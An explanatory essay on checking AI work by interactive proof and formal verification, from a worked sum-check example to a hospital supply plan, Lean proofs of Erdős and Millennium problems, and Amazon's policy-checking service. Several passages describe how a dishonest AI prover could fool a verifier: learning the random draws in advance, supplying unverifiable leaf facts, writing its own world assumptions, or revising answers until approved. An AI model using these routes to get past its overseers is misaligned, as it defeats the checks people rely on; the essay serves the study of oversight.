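# Formal claims and real-world consequences when AI plans are checked by proof

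## What an interactive proof guarantees and what a plan review asks

An interactive proof is a procedure that lets a weak party check a powerful party's claim without having to trust that party. The powerful party, the prover, states the claim and answers questions about it. The weak party, the verifier, asks the questions, some of them chosen at random, and then accepts or rejects the claim. Computer scientists introduced the idea in the 1980s, and it is now a standard tool in cryptography and in complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory it takes to solve problems. More recently, AI safety researchers have adopted it, with an AI as the prover and a person, a simple program or both as the verifier. AI systems now produce long, intricate work, including plans, that the people responsible for it do not have time to check line by line. An interactive proof could let them check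 it with much less work than redoing it would take.

In *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems*, Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1985) gave the definition of an interactive proof that later work builds on. They contrasted a proof "written down in a book" with one a lecturer gives in class. The writer of a book has to answer every possible question in advance, while the lecturer can answer questions when listeners interrupt.

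Two properties make such an exchange a proof. Completeness means that an honest prover can get the verifier to accept a true claim. Soundness means that the verifier rejects a false claim with high probability, whatever the prover does, even if the prover has unlimited computing power, knows the verifier's program and lies at any point. The probability comes only from the verifier's own random choices, so, as Goldwasser and colleagues point out, the verifier needs to trust only its own coin tosses. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same two conditions, with an AI as the prover. This approach is appealing because soundness in this sense does not require a judgment about the AI's motives.

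Many definitions require only that the verifier accept a true claim with probability at least 2/3 and a false one with probability at most 1/3. Repetition can make the error much smaller. If the honest prover never fails, the verifier can run the procedure twenty times with fresh random choices and reject at the first failure. A dishonest prover who passes one run with probability 1/3 passes all twenty less than once in three billion attempts.

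### The sum-check protocol on a small formula

The sum-check protocol shows where this assurance comes from. Lund, Fortnow and colleagues (1992) introduced the technique behind it in *Algebraic Methods for Interactive Proof Systems*, and Thaler's textbook *Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge* (2022) treats the protocol as the most important single tool for building efficient interactive proofs. The protocol checks one kind of claim, the sum of a formula's values over every way of setting its variables to 0 or 1. The prover computes this sum and announces it. With 30 variables, the prover adds over a billion values, while the verifier evaluates the formula only once.

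This example uses the formula g(x, y) = xy + 2x + y, with all arithmetic done modulo 97. Only the remainder after division by 97 counts (so 105 and 8 are the same number), which leaves exactly 97 numbers for the verifier to draw from. Because 97 is prime, equations behave much as they do in school algebra. When x and y are each 0 or 1, the four values are g(0,0) = 0, g(0,1) = 1, g(1,0) = 2 and g(1,1) = 4, which add up to 7. With two variables anyone can compute this sum by hand, but the example assumes that the verifier can't do that much computation.

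The prover claims that the four values of g add up to 7. In the first round it sends the formula 5X + 1, which is the sum over y with x left open: g(X,0) + g(X,1) = 2X + (3X + 1). The verifier cannot directly confirm that this formula is right, but it can check that it fits the claim, since the formula gives 1 at X = 0 and 6 at X = 1, and 1 + 6 = 7. The verifier then draws a random number, 10, and calculates that the formula gives 51 there. Now it only has to check whether g(10,0) + g(10,1) is 51.

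In the second round the prover sends 11Y + 20, which should be g(10, Y). Its values at 0 and 1 are 20 and 31, which add up to 51, as required. The verifier draws again, gets 3, and computes 11 × 3 + 20 = 53. It then checks this value without the prover by putting 10 and 3 into the original formula, gets 30 + 20 + 3 = 53, and accepts.

Suppose instead that the prover claims 8. It cannot send 5X + 1, because that line's values at 0 and 1 add up to 7 and the verifier would reject at once. It has to send a different line, such as 6X + 1, and then keep its later answers consistent with that line.

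| | Prover claims 7 | Prover claims 8 |
|---|---|---|
| First message | 5X + 1 | 6X + 1 |
| Values at 0 and 1 | 1 + 6 = 7, fits | 1 + 7 = 8, fits |
| Value at the first draw, 10 | 51 | 61 |
| Second message | 11Y + 20 | 21Y + 20 |
| Values at 0 and 1 | 20 + 31 = 51, fits | 20 + 41 = 61, fits |
| Value at the second draw, 3 | 53 | 83 |
| Verifier's own g(10,3) | 53, accept | 53, reject |

The lying prover would have escaped in the first round if the verifier had drawn 0, the only point where the false line 6X + 1 meets the true line 5X + 1. Its claim about g(0, Y) would then have been true, and it could have told the truth from then on. The chance of that draw is 1 in 97. The prover can choose which draw will save it, but it cannot have two such draws, because two different straight lines agree in at most one point. If the first draw goes against it, it gets a second chance with the same odds,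 so its total chance of escaping is at most 2/97, or about 2.1 per cent. (The exact figure for the best strategy is 193/9409, slightly less, because the second chance matters only when the first has failed.) The verifier must also check that each message is a straight line, since a curve of degree 50 could cross the true line in 50 places.

Thaler gives the general bound as vd/|F|, where v is the number of variables, d the highest power to which any one variable appears, and |F| the number of elements to draw from. Here v is 2 and d is 1, so the bound is 2/97. *Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol* (2024) replaces d with the total degree of the formula, which is 2 here because of the term xy, and gets a looser bound of 4/97. Neither bound matters much in practice, because real systems draw from between 2^128 and 2^256 elements, which makes the liar's chance negligible.

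The algebra spreads a single error over nearly all the points that the verifier might draw, so checking one random point is enough. If the verifier instead checked one of the four original values at random, the liar could hide its surplus of 1 in a single value and escape detection three times out of four. With 30 variables, it would escape almost always.

The guarantee depends on the prover not knowing the verifier's random draws in advance. A prover who knew that the first draw would be 10 could send 56X + 73. Modulo 97, its values at 0 and 1 are 73 and 32, which add up to 8, and its value at 10 is 51, the true value, so the verifier would be certain to accept the false claim. Thaler observes that, for the same reason, a transcript of an interactive proof need not convince a third person. A later reader has to trust that the verifier drew its numbers at random, and only after the prover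 had committed itself.

The proof depends even more on the last line of the table, where the verifier computes g(10,3) itself. Until then, the verifier has only compared the prover's messages with one another, using nothing about the formula g except that no variable appears to a higher power than 1. A dishonest prover can pass all of these comparisons by keeping its messages consistent. If the verifier had to ask the prover for g(10,3), the prover would answer 83 and the verifier would accept the false sum of 8. Georgetown University's *Lecture 4* contains a longer example, in which the prover claims 2 where the true sum is 1, keeps its messages consistent through three rounds, and fails only when the verifier's own evaluation gives 450 instead of the prover's 60.

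A fact like g(10,3) is a leaf fact, a small fact at which an argument stops and which the verifier must settle without further argument. The original protocol of Lund and colleagues also ends in a leaf fact. Its claim concerns a quantity called the permanent of a large table of numbers, and the exchange reduces the table to one row and one column, so that the verifier can read off the answer. The interaction reduces a false claim step by step to one that the verifier can see for itself is false. Without a leaf fact that the verifier can settle, the earlier steps can detect only contradictions.

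Shamir (1992), in *IP = PSPACE*, used this technique to prove that the problems whose answers a verifier can check by interaction in polynomial time are exactly those a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs. "Polynomial" means that the number of steps or amount of memory grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. A weak verifier can therefore check answers that, as far as anyone knows, it could never work out itself in a reasonable time, such as whether the first player can force a win in a complicated game with a limited number of moves.

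The protocol can check logical claims once they are rewritten as arithmetic. With 1 for true and 0 for false, "y and z" becomes yz, "not y" becomes 1 − y, and "y or z" becomes y + z − yz. The rule "the company has a licence and no suspension" becomes L(1 − S). The formula and the rule agree when L and S are each 0 or 1. But the verifier may draw L = 10 and S = 3, where the formula gives −20, or 77 modulo 97. The formula has a value there even though those inputs describe no actual company, whereas a human judge can only give opinions on actual companies.

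### A plan of 10,000 steps

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) describe what they consider arguably the most important situation for safety, in which an AI proposes a plan in ordinary language and then argues, perhaps at great length, that it will have the desired outcome. They note that the classical methods for checking a powerful prover apply only to tasks with a mathematically precise definition. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) likewise observe in *How to Avoid Debate* that the older theorems require a computation that is written out exactly, while the tasks for which people want oversight of AI depend on human judgement or on outside sources such as the web.

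Suppose a hospital group buys all its medicines from one distributor, and an AI proposes moving the entire supply to a new one. Its 10,000-step plan specifies which drug moves on which date, how much reserve stock each pharmacy holds during the changeover, which substitute a ward uses where the new distributor does not carry the usual product, and who signs what. The AI claims that the move is safe for patients and saves money. The verifier is the group's chief pharmacist, who has a small staff and some checking software. At five minutes a step, one person would need more than 800 hours, or about five months of full-time work, to read the plan, and would still have to judge how the steps fit together.

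The AI argues for its plan from the top down. The move is safe if every ward has the drugs it needs every day. That holds if the orders cover the demand, the distributor is allowed and able to deliver, and the substitutes are adequate. The AI splits each of these claims into smaller ones until it reaches leaf facts, which are of four different kinds.

The verifier can compute some of the leaves itself. One states that the order totals match the demand table: for every drug, the quantities on order add up to what the hospitals expect to use. A spreadsheet can check this, and anyone who repeats the calculation gets the same result. Heavier calculations can be practical to check too. The demand table might itself be the product of two others, one with the number of patients per diagnosis at each hospital and one with the doses that each diagnosis requires. Thaler describes a test, published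 by Freivalds in 1977, that checks such a product without multiplying the tables again. The verifier multiplies both sides by a single column of numbers, built from one random draw, and compares the results. For tables with n rows and n columns, this takes on the order of n² steps, while the fastest known multiplication takes roughly n^2.37. Matching the order totals to the demand table does not show whether the table is a good guide to what the wards will actually use.

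Other leaves have to be looked up. No calculation can establish that the new distributor holds a wholesale licence, so the pharmacist, or the software, has to query the regulator's register. Theorists call such a source an oracle, meaning that one can query it but not inspect how it reaches its answers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues write that the things an oracle can stand for include search results, sensor readings and human judgement. A register can be out of date, or the entry may belong to a company with a similar name, but people agree on where to look, and two people who look on the same day will find the same entry.

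At one step, the new distributor does not stock the epilepsy drug that the hospitals use, and the plan names a substitute that is "acceptable". This leaf fact is a judgement. The verifier can ask a pharmacist, who also serves as an oracle, but there is no register to check the answer against. One pharmacist may accept the substitute for everybody, while another may accept it for new patients but refuse it for those who have gone years without a seizure on the old product. Their answers may also depend on how the verifier describes the patient. If they disagree, no third source can show which of them is mistaken unless the group first decides what "acceptable" should mean.

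The last kind concerns the future. The plan works only if deliveries continue through a winter shortage, and nobody can establish in September that they will. The pharmacist can look up or compute related facts, namely that the contract has a clause on priority deliveries, that the warehouse holds six weeks of stock, and that the distributor missed few deliveries last winter. Even if all of these are true, the lorries can still fail to arrive in January.

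Current tools for supervising AI agents already break their work into pieces like these. *FormalJudge*, a system from early 2026, has a language model translate the user's intentions into a formal specification and extract "atomic facts" from the record of what an agent did. A solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical conditions can all hold together, then checks the facts against the specification. *FormalJudge* describes the solver's verdict as a proof that does not depend on any neural network's reasoning. That is correct for the step from the facts to the verdict, but the facts and the specification still come from a language model, which may have mistranslated either. For the hospital plan, such a solver could confirm without error that the move is safe if the totals match, the licence is valid, the substitute is acceptable and the deliveries continue, but it could not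 help establish whether the last two conditions hold.

### What the plan review lacks

The sum-check verifier had three advantages that are easy to overlook, and the hospital's pharmacist has none of them for the plan as a whole. The claim had an exact meaning, the formula contained everything that could affect the answer, and checking the one fact left at the end took two small multiplications and two additions.

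One loss comes from vague predicates such as "safe" and "acceptable", whose boundaries nobody has defined. "The sum is 7" is already true or false, but "the move is safe" is neither until someone decides how many late doses, for which patients and compared with what, would make it unsafe. Soundness applies to false claims and completeness to true ones, so neither guarantees anything about a claim with no settled truth value. This is worse than a rise in the error probability from 2/97 to some larger figure, because there is no longer an event whose probability one could state. The group can sharpen the word, for example by ruling that a substitute is acceptable if it appears on the group's approved list. The pharmacist's judgement is then replaced by a lookup, but the claim has also changed, since a drug on the list can be quite wrong for a patient with failing kidneys.

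A second loss comes from open-world consequences, the effects of a plan that lie outside any description of it. No event in the world can change the sum of xy + 2x + y to 9, but the supply plan can have effects that its steps don't mention. After losing its largest customer, the old distributor may close a depot that also served the local hospices. Two neighbouring hospital groups may move to the same new distributor in the same month and fill up its warehouse. Neither event is among the plan's 10,000 steps, so the AI could argue flawlessly for every step without mentioning either. To prove something about consequences, someone must first describe how actions lead to them and decide how far that description extends.

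The remaining loss concerns leaf facts that nobody can look up, such as whether the substitute is acceptable and whether the winter deliveries will continue. For these, the pharmacist is in nearly the same position as the verifier who had to ask the prover for g(10,3). She can check that the AI's statements agree with one another, but a consistent liar will pass. The deliveries are the worse case. She can ask someone about the substitute, though asking takes effort and the answer may be wrong or wavering. Nobody can tell her whether the deliveries will continue, and this is a problem even if the AI is honest. It may believe that they will, and it may be right, but on the day of the review it can't give an answer that would settle the matter, so completeness is threatened as well as soundness.

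Replacing such leaves with ones that the pharmacist can check can move the assumption to another step. Instead of "deliveries continue through the shortage", the argument could stop at "the contract imposes a penalty for every missed delivery". She can verify that in a minute, but the wards need the medicine in January, and the step from the penalty to the medicine is now an assumption about how the distributor will behave when it is short of stock itself.

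## Claims turned into logic: theorem statements and company rules

Mathematics is the easiest case because its claims have exact meanings and their truth depends only on the definitions, so the only thing that can go wrong is the translation into formal logic. Many mathematicians now write theorems and proofs in Lean, a programming language with a small core program, the kernel, that checks every step of a proof against a few logical axioms. An AI can write the proof, and nobody has to trust the AI, because the kernel rejects any step that does not follow. But the kernel establishes only that the theorem, as written in Lean, follows from the axioms. Whether that theorem matches the question people wanted answered is a leaf fact, which someone has to settle by comparing the two.

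### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

In *Formalization of Erdős problems*, Boris Alexeev describes how, one night in late November 2025, he gave several open problems to Aristotle, an AI system from Harmonic that writes proofs in Lean. By morning it had solved number 124 in an online collection of more than 1,100 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025), a discussion among Lean users in the Zulip Chat Archive, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard first asked for someone who knew the problem to confirm that the Lean statement was right. Thomas Bloom, who runs the collection, replied that the proof was correct but that Erdős had asked two versions of the question, and Aristotle had solved the easier one.

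The harder version dates from a 1996 paper by Erdős and three co-authors, and according to Alexeev it still appeared to be open in December 2025. Erdős restated the problem with different hypotheses shortly before his death, and may not have noticed that the new version had a simple solution. Bloom speculated that Erdős might simply have miswritten it. So the Lean statement matched a version Erdős had published, which may not have been the question he meant to ask.

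Alexeev also ran into simpler mistakes. The Lean version of problem 480 required m, instead of n, to be nonzero, and Aristotle found a counterexample that relied on this error. Problem 56 lacked a hypothesis that mathematicians had taken for granted. The known counterexample to it used a parameter equal to 212, but Aristotle refuted the statement as written with numbers as small as 2.

The trouble with problem 480 also involved what Lean users call junk values. A function in Lean has to return something for every input, so in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, any number divided by zero is 0. If a hospital wrote its delivery rules in Lean using Mathlib, the rule "the average delay per delivery is under one hour" would hold for a ward that received no deliveries, because its average would be 0 divided by 0.

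In *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025) examined how common such mismatches are in miniF2F, a set of 488 competition and textbook problems, each written in English and Lean, that researchers use to compare theorem-proving AIs. They corrected more than 300 of the Lean statements. Sixteen were impossible to prove as written because of errors such as a missing bracket or the wrong library function. Many more were too easy because they left out part of the question, added a helpful assumption, or included the answer that contestants had to find. On the 45 test problems with the worst simplifications, one leading prover solved 37 of the original statements and 27 of the corrected ones.

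The three researchers also tested the full process of turning an English problem into a proof. One AI translated each problem into Lean, a second proved the Lean statement, and people compared the result with the original problem. The published accuracies were 97 per cent for translation and 69 per cent for proof. If their errors were unrelated, the combination should have solved about 67 per cent of the problems (0.97 × 0.69), but it solved about 36 per cent. Both published figures overstated performance. The proof figure came from tests on statements that were often too easy. The translation figure came from an AI judge, which compared the original English with an English version of the Lean. Lean experts who checked the same translator's work put its accuracy at 66 per cent.

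That last comparison is a little unfair to the AI judge, since its figure allowed the translator 128 attempts per problem, while the experts looked only at the first attempt that Lean could read. But the extra attempts are themselves a problem, because they give the judge more chances to approve a bad translation. If a judge wrongly approves 5 per cent of bad translations, and its mistakes are independent, it will approve at least one of 128 bad translations more than 99 per cent of the time. Repeating the sum-check protocol makes a false claim less likely to be accepted because the prover has to pass every run, whereas here the translator needed only one attempt to pass. When the translator had a single attempt per problem, the AI judge was mostly stricter than the experts.

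People can also disagree about whether a theorem is the one its announcement describes. In October 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that pure Yang–Mills theory, a framework underlying particle physics, exists in a precise mathematical sense. It presented this as part of one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions with a million-dollar reward each. The mathematical physicist Peter Woit objected in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the official description of the prize problem excludes this "weak" kind of existence proof unless it comes with further results, which OpenAI had not supplied. Woit is a hostile critic, but his objection is to a sentence in the press release, which Lean's kernel doesn't check, so it doesn't depend on finding a fault in the Lean code.

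### Checking the statement

A statement is usually far shorter than its proof. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found with the company's AI in November 2026 runs to 17 million lines of Lean. The hypothesis takes only a few lines to state, because Mathlib already defines the function it is about. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported that the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the statement and the proof within a day. They ran a copy of the proof, stripped of anything that could execute as a program, through several independently written checkers. Those checkers can't determine whether the few lines of the statement express the hypothesis correctly.

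Other projects divide the work in the same way. On Lean's public leaderboard for AI provers, people review each new problem before it goes into the benchmark, and a program then verifies the solutions. Auguste Poiroux, whose team had used AI agents to formalize a long argument, said in a Zulip Chat Archive thread (2025) that the team had manually checked the "critical" Lean statements. Checking only those statements saves a lot of reading, provided the team has picked the right ones.

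An AI prover can help check a formal statement for mistakes. If it finds that the number 2 is a counterexample to a respected conjecture, or proves the conjecture in a few lines, the statement is probably wrong. Alexeev found several of his errors this way. The test works best when the mistake makes the statement false or trivial. A statement that is only slightly weaker than intended may be just as hard to prove, in which case the test won't reveal the mistake.

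Reviewers can also look at what a formal rule allows instead of reading the rule itself. In *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025) built a tool for access policies, which determine who may use which data in a cloud system. The tool computes the set of requests that a policy permits and has a language model summarize it in readable form. It then measures how closely the summary matches the exact set, and uses the exact version instead if the match is too poor. In a user study, accuracy on the hardest part of reviewing a policy change rose from 39 to 93 per cent. The summary is a translation back into readable terms, like the one the AI judge used on miniF2F, but here the tool calculates its accuracy.

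A correct statement with a correct formal proof does not show that the accompanying explanation is correct. In September 2026 OpenAI released a solution to another Millennium problem, about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, as both a paper and Lean code. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared the two in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* and found that they contain different arguments. For example, one estimate in the paper assumes control over four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean theorem assumes control over five and therefore proves less. They accept that the Lean code proves the theorem and do not say that the paper is wrong, only that the code gives no assurance that it is right. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reported OpenAI's reply that its models may have found two distinct proofs.

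A chatbot can correct a faulty proof while translating it into Lean, as Bastounis and colleagues show with an example from school algebra. They gave a chatbot a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof wrongly factors the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the original expression equals 1. When asked to write this argument in Lean, the chatbot used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the result. An AI whose only goal is a proof that Lean accepts has an incentive to repair or replace the argument it was supposed to translate. In the hospital, a solver might approve the supply plan for one reason while the pharmacist reads a different, false one, which she might then rely on during the next shortage.

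Bastounis and colleagues point out that translating the Lean proof back into English doesn't remove the difficulty, because someone then has to check that translation too. They also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem, the standard example of a task that no program can perform in every case. So no program can translate all mathematical prose correctly, but people can still check a particular translation.

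### Checking a chatbot against company policy

Companies write their rules for readers who fill in the gaps with common sense, and often nobody has decided what a rule means in an unusual case. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (An, Bayless and colleagues) describes Automated Reasoning checks, an Amazon Web Services service that turns such rules into logic and tests a chatbot's answers against them.

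The first stage happens once for each policy. A language model splits the document into passages and turns them into variables and rules, such as "if it is low season, the admission fee is 0.75 times the base fee". Staff who know the policy can read the rules, try them on test questions and correct them. For readers who do not know the formal notation, the service displays the rules in English built from fixed templates, so no language model can add anything to them.

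In the second stage, which runs for each answer, three language models separately translate the question and answer into premises and a conclusion. A solver compares the translations by their logical content, since formulas that look different can mean the same thing. By default, the service continues only if all three translations support the same claim. The solver then determines whether the rules and premises force the conclusion to be true ("valid"), force it to be false ("invalid") or allow it to be either true or false ("satisfiable"). If the premises contradict the rules, the result is "impossible".

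In the researchers' example, a senior citizen with $35.40 asks whether that is enough to visit a park in low season, and a chatbot says no. The low-season fee is $37.50. With the 40 per cent senior discount, a $10 processing fee and 10 per cent tax, the visit costs $35.75 without credits. Visitors can also buy credits at 60 cents each, and every credit pays one dollar of the fee, although using credits caps the discount at 25 per cent. The fee is then $38.125 before tax, including the processing fee. Fifteen credits cost $9 and leave $23.125 to pay in cash, which comes to $32.125, or about $35.34 with tax, so the senior can afford the visit. The service found this case and returned "satisfiable", while two of Anthropic's language models both judged the chatbot's answer valid.

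The verdict still depends on how the service interpreted the policy, which puts the tax on "the final expense". The calculation above takes this to mean what the visitor spends. If the park instead taxes the full fee of $38.125, the route with credits costs $35.94. If the senior discount also applies automatically, the cheapest visit costs $35.75, and the chatbot was right. The solver's arithmetic is correct under either reading, but only the park can say which one it meant.

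An and colleagues tested the service on 563 questions and answers about written policies, three times each, and report a "soundness" of 99.4 per cent. They use the word differently from the theory of interactive proofs. Their figure is the percentage of all decisions, including those on correct answers, that were not wrong approvals. A service that approved nothing would therefore score 100 per cent. The researchers acknowledge this and also report recall, the share of correct answers that the service approves.

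| | One translation | At least two of three agree | All three agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers approved, out of 1,131 | 317 | 191 | 169 |
| Wrong answers approved, out of 558 | 27 | 14 | 10 |
| Wrong answers as a share of approvals | 7.8% | 6.8% | 5.6% |
| "Soundness" as Amazon's researchers define it | 98.4% | 99.2% | 99.4% |

When all three translations had to agree, the service approved about 15 per cent of the correct answers, and about one approval in eighteen was wrong. Three language models voting on the same answers without a solver approved more than twice as many correct ones, and about one in thirteen of their approvals (7.6 per cent) was wrong. Formal checking therefore made approvals modestly more reliable but much less useful, because it left most correct answers unapproved. An and colleagues think this trade-off is worthwhile where a wrong approval does real harm,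 since a company can pass the remaining answers to a person or have the chatbot revise them.

Requiring all three translators to agree cut the approval rate for wrong answers from 4.8 per cent to 1.8 per cent. If their mistakes had been independent, the rate should have fallen to about 0.01 per cent. Similar language models may misread a sentence in similar ways. The three translators also translate every answer into the vocabulary of one policy model, which no person had corrected in this test, and their agreement about an answer does not fix errors in that model's rules.

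The 1.8 per cent figure is the closest equivalent here to the soundness error of an interactive proof, but it is an average over one set of answers, and the researchers made most of the wrong ones mechanically, for instance by deleting a condition or reversing a yes. An interactive proof has to withstand the most deceptive possible prover. A chatbot comes a little closer to such a prover when it revises its answer until the service approves. On real company policies, three rounds of revision raised the share of approved answers from 9 to 46 per cent. In a separate test with up to ten rounds, the service approved an answer to one of 14 questions that could not be answered from the source text, while the other methods approved between 9 and 14. This result is encouraging, but 14 questions is a very small sample, and the chatbot was not trying to deceive anyone.

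When the translations conflict, the service returns the verdict "translation ambiguous" with two of them and a situation that fits one but not the other, so that a person can see how they differ. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) applies a similar method to 64 safety requirements for a dialysis machine, using repeated translation to reveal alternative readings before anyone relies on the rules.

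Some ambiguities need a decision from the people responsible for the policy. An and colleagues found one in the refund policy of the airline Ryanair, which says passengers may be entitled to a refund after a delay of at least five hours but does not make clear whether this includes passengers who flew anyway. Elsewhere the policy denied refunds to anyone who missed a flight that operated, then made an exception for people whom the airline had refused to board. The first translation into logic missed the exception, and the verdict "impossible" revealed the conflict. After several hours of human correction, wrong approvals on a small test fell from two to none, and correct approvals rose from 11 to 20 out of 44. The people making the corrections had used some of the test questions, so these numbers probably overstate the improvement.

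### One more hour

"Harmless" is harder to formalize than Ryanair's five hours, because it is vague as well as open to different readings. Even when everyone agrees on the kind of harm, there seems to be no exact hour at which a delay becomes harmful. Comparing translations may not reveal this problem. Given the rule "a delay must not harm the patient", three language models may each introduce a true-or-false variable named delayIsHarmful, and the solver will report perfect agreement even though nobody has determined when the variable is true. In *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, Young (2025) uses information theory to argue that any specification of a concept like "harm" must be incomplete.

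An argument can exploit this gap even when every step looks right. Suppose a ward expects its epilepsy drug at eight on Monday morning. A delay of zero hours is harmless, and it seems that if a delay of any length is harmless, one more hour is harmless too. An AI could apply this rule 1,000 times and conclude that a delay of 1,000 hours, almost six weeks, is harmless. Philosophers call this a sorites, after the Greek word for a heap, because the ancient version asked which grain of sand you would have to remove for a heap to stop being one. Each step is logically valid, and a solver would confirm it. A plan of 10,000 steps could contain the same argument in pieces if it kept delaying a delivery by an hour and the pharmacist compared each new time only with the previous one.

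The philosopher Ernest Adams proved a theorem that explains what goes wrong. Call the probability that a claim is false its uncertainty. In a valid argument, the uncertainty of the conclusion is at most the sum of the uncertainties of the premises:

u(C) ≤ u(P₁) + u(P₂) + … + u(Pₙ)

If the conclusion of a valid argument is false, at least one premise must be false. The probability that the conclusion is false is therefore no greater than the probability that at least one premise is false, which is no greater than the sum of the premises' separate probabilities of being false.

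In the delay example, "if n hours are harmless, so are n + 1" can be read as denying only that n hours are harmless while n + 1 hours are not. If each of these premises has an uncertainty of 0.001 and the claim about zero hours is certain, the uncertainties of ten premises add up to 0.01, so a delay of ten hours is harmless with probability at least 0.99. For 1,000 premises the total is 1, and the theorem guarantees only that the conclusion has a probability of at least 0, which is true of any claim. If the errors were independent, all 1,000 premises would be true with probability 0.999^1000, or about 0.37.

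A reviewer can use the theorem to work out how certain the steps of an argument need to be. To guarantee that a 10,000-step argument has a total uncertainty below 0.01, the average step must have an uncertainty below one in a million. The order totals can easily meet that standard because a spreadsheet can add them up, but a pharmacist's opinion has no hope of meeting it. The sum is only an upper limit, and many arguments have less uncertainty than that. This is particularly true of arguments with what theorists of debate call stability, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of subclaims barely change the probability of the conclusion.

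Adams was writing about uncertainty, but the pharmacist could know exactly how much of the drug remains in the patient's blood after seven hours and still hesitate over "harmless" because the word is vague. Dorothy Edgington extended the theorem to such cases in *Vagueness by Degrees* (1997). She gave each vague claim a "verity", a degree of closeness to clear truth, which is 1 for clearly true claims and 0 for clearly false ones. In her account, verities combine by the rules of probability, so Adams's theorem still applies. The conclusion of a valid argument can fall short of clear truth by no more than the sum of the premises' shortfalls.

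Verities differ in this way from the degrees of truth in standard fuzzy logic, where "A and B" gets the lower of the two values. If "this delay is harmless" has degree 0.5, fuzzy logic also gives 0.5 to "this delay is harmless and not harmless", while Edgington gives that contradiction 0. Her account therefore keeps ordinary logic, so a solver that uses it can keep working. If the verity of "harmless" falls evenly from 1 at zero hours to 0 at 1,000, each premise falls short of 1 by only 0.001, so every premise is almost clearly true, although the argument is valid and its conclusion is clearly false.

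No patient with epilepsy could wait that long, and the theorem lets the pharmacist use that knowledge to check her ratings. Suppose she is sure that a delay of 48 hours would be harmful. The first 48 premises then lead from a clear truth to a clear falsehood, so their shortfalls must add up to at least 1, an average of about 0.02. If she has given each premise a shortfall of 0.001, her ratings are inconsistent, and she can discover this by judging the conclusion directly as well as the steps. But nobody can grade "harmless" precisely enough for a long argument, where changing every shortfall from 0.001 to 0.0001 raises the guaranteed verity after 1,000 steps from 0 to 0.9.

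Epistemicists, of whom Timothy Williamson is the best known, deny that vague claims come in degrees of truth. They hold that a vague word has a sharp boundary but that people cannot know where it lies. On this view, a delay stops being harmless at an exact point, so one of the 1,000 premises is false. If a reviewer is sure the boundary lies somewhere in those 1,000 hours and thinks each hour equally likely, each premise has a 0.001 probability of being false. Because only one premise can be false, the uncertainty of the conclusion equals the sum of the premises' uncertainties, which is 1, the maximum Adams's theorem allows.

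Williamson argues that we don't know where the boundary is because it depends on how people use the word, in ways too complicated to trace. If people used the word slightly differently, the boundary would move, so anyone who guessed right in a borderline case would be right only by luck. Critics find it hard to believe that the habits of English speakers could fix the boundary of "harmless" to the minute.

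If the epistemicists are right, "the delay is harmless" is true or false even before anyone makes it precise, so soundness and completeness apply to it. The verifier still cannot settle this leaf fact. Near the boundary between harmless and harmful delays, an honest AI cannot tell which side a delay falls on any better than the pharmacist can, so it cannot get every true claim accepted. The pharmacist can approve delays well inside the harmless range and decline to rule on the others, much as Amazon's service does when its translators disagree.

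She could also state the argument in hours instead of using the word, and limit the total delay to four hours. A solver can then add up a thousand small postponements and reject the plan if they exceed the limit. An epistemicist would say that the hospital may have put the limit in the wrong place, while Edgington would say that there is no hidden boundary it should have matched. Either way, the proof shows only whether the delay is within the limit. A delay of three hours and 59 minutes passes and one of four hours and one minute fails, although no pharmacist thinks those two minutes matter to the patient.

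## Proofs inside a model of the world: Guaranteed Safe AI

A four-hour limit has an exact meaning, but proving that a plan will meet it requires facts about warehouses, lorries and roads. The hospital can set the limit but not these facts, which enter the proof as assumptions. If they are wrong, a plan that was proved to meet the limit may still exceed it.

In the 1990s two software researchers, Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave, worked out how the parts of such a proof fit together. The requirement, R, is what people want to happen in the world. The specification, S, describes what the machine will do, using only things that the machine can detect or control. The assumptions, W, describe how the world behaves whichever machine anyone builds. The developers then have to show that

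W, S ⊢ R

which means that R follows logically from W and S together.

Suppose the hospital wants every order on the ward by noon (R). Its ordering program sends each order to the warehouse by midnight (S), and any order that reaches the warehouse by midnight gets to the ward by noon (W). R follows from S and W. If snow closes the road, W is false. The proof is still valid, but the pharmacist can no longer use it to determine whether the drugs will arrive. Rechecking the proof would not reveal the problem, because a proof checker only compares formulas with one another.

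A dishonest AI that writes the assumptions as well as the plan can prove almost any requirement by assuming something strong enough. If two of its assumptions contradict each other, every requirement follows from them, including "no patient will ever die". So someone has to examine the world model W independently, even if the proof is valid.

### Correct software on a wet runway

On 14 September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy rain, ran off the end of the runway and hit an earth bank. Two of the 70 people on board died. According to the Polish investigators' report, the aircraft's software delayed its braking. Reversing the engines' thrust in mid-air can destroy an aircraft, and so can raising the ground spoilers, the panels on the wings that remove lift after landing. The software therefore allowed both only when the aircraft was on the ground. It could not detect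 this directly, so it checked whether the aircraft's weight was compressing both main landing legs. For the spoilers only, it also accepted wheels turning at a speed equivalent to 72 knots.

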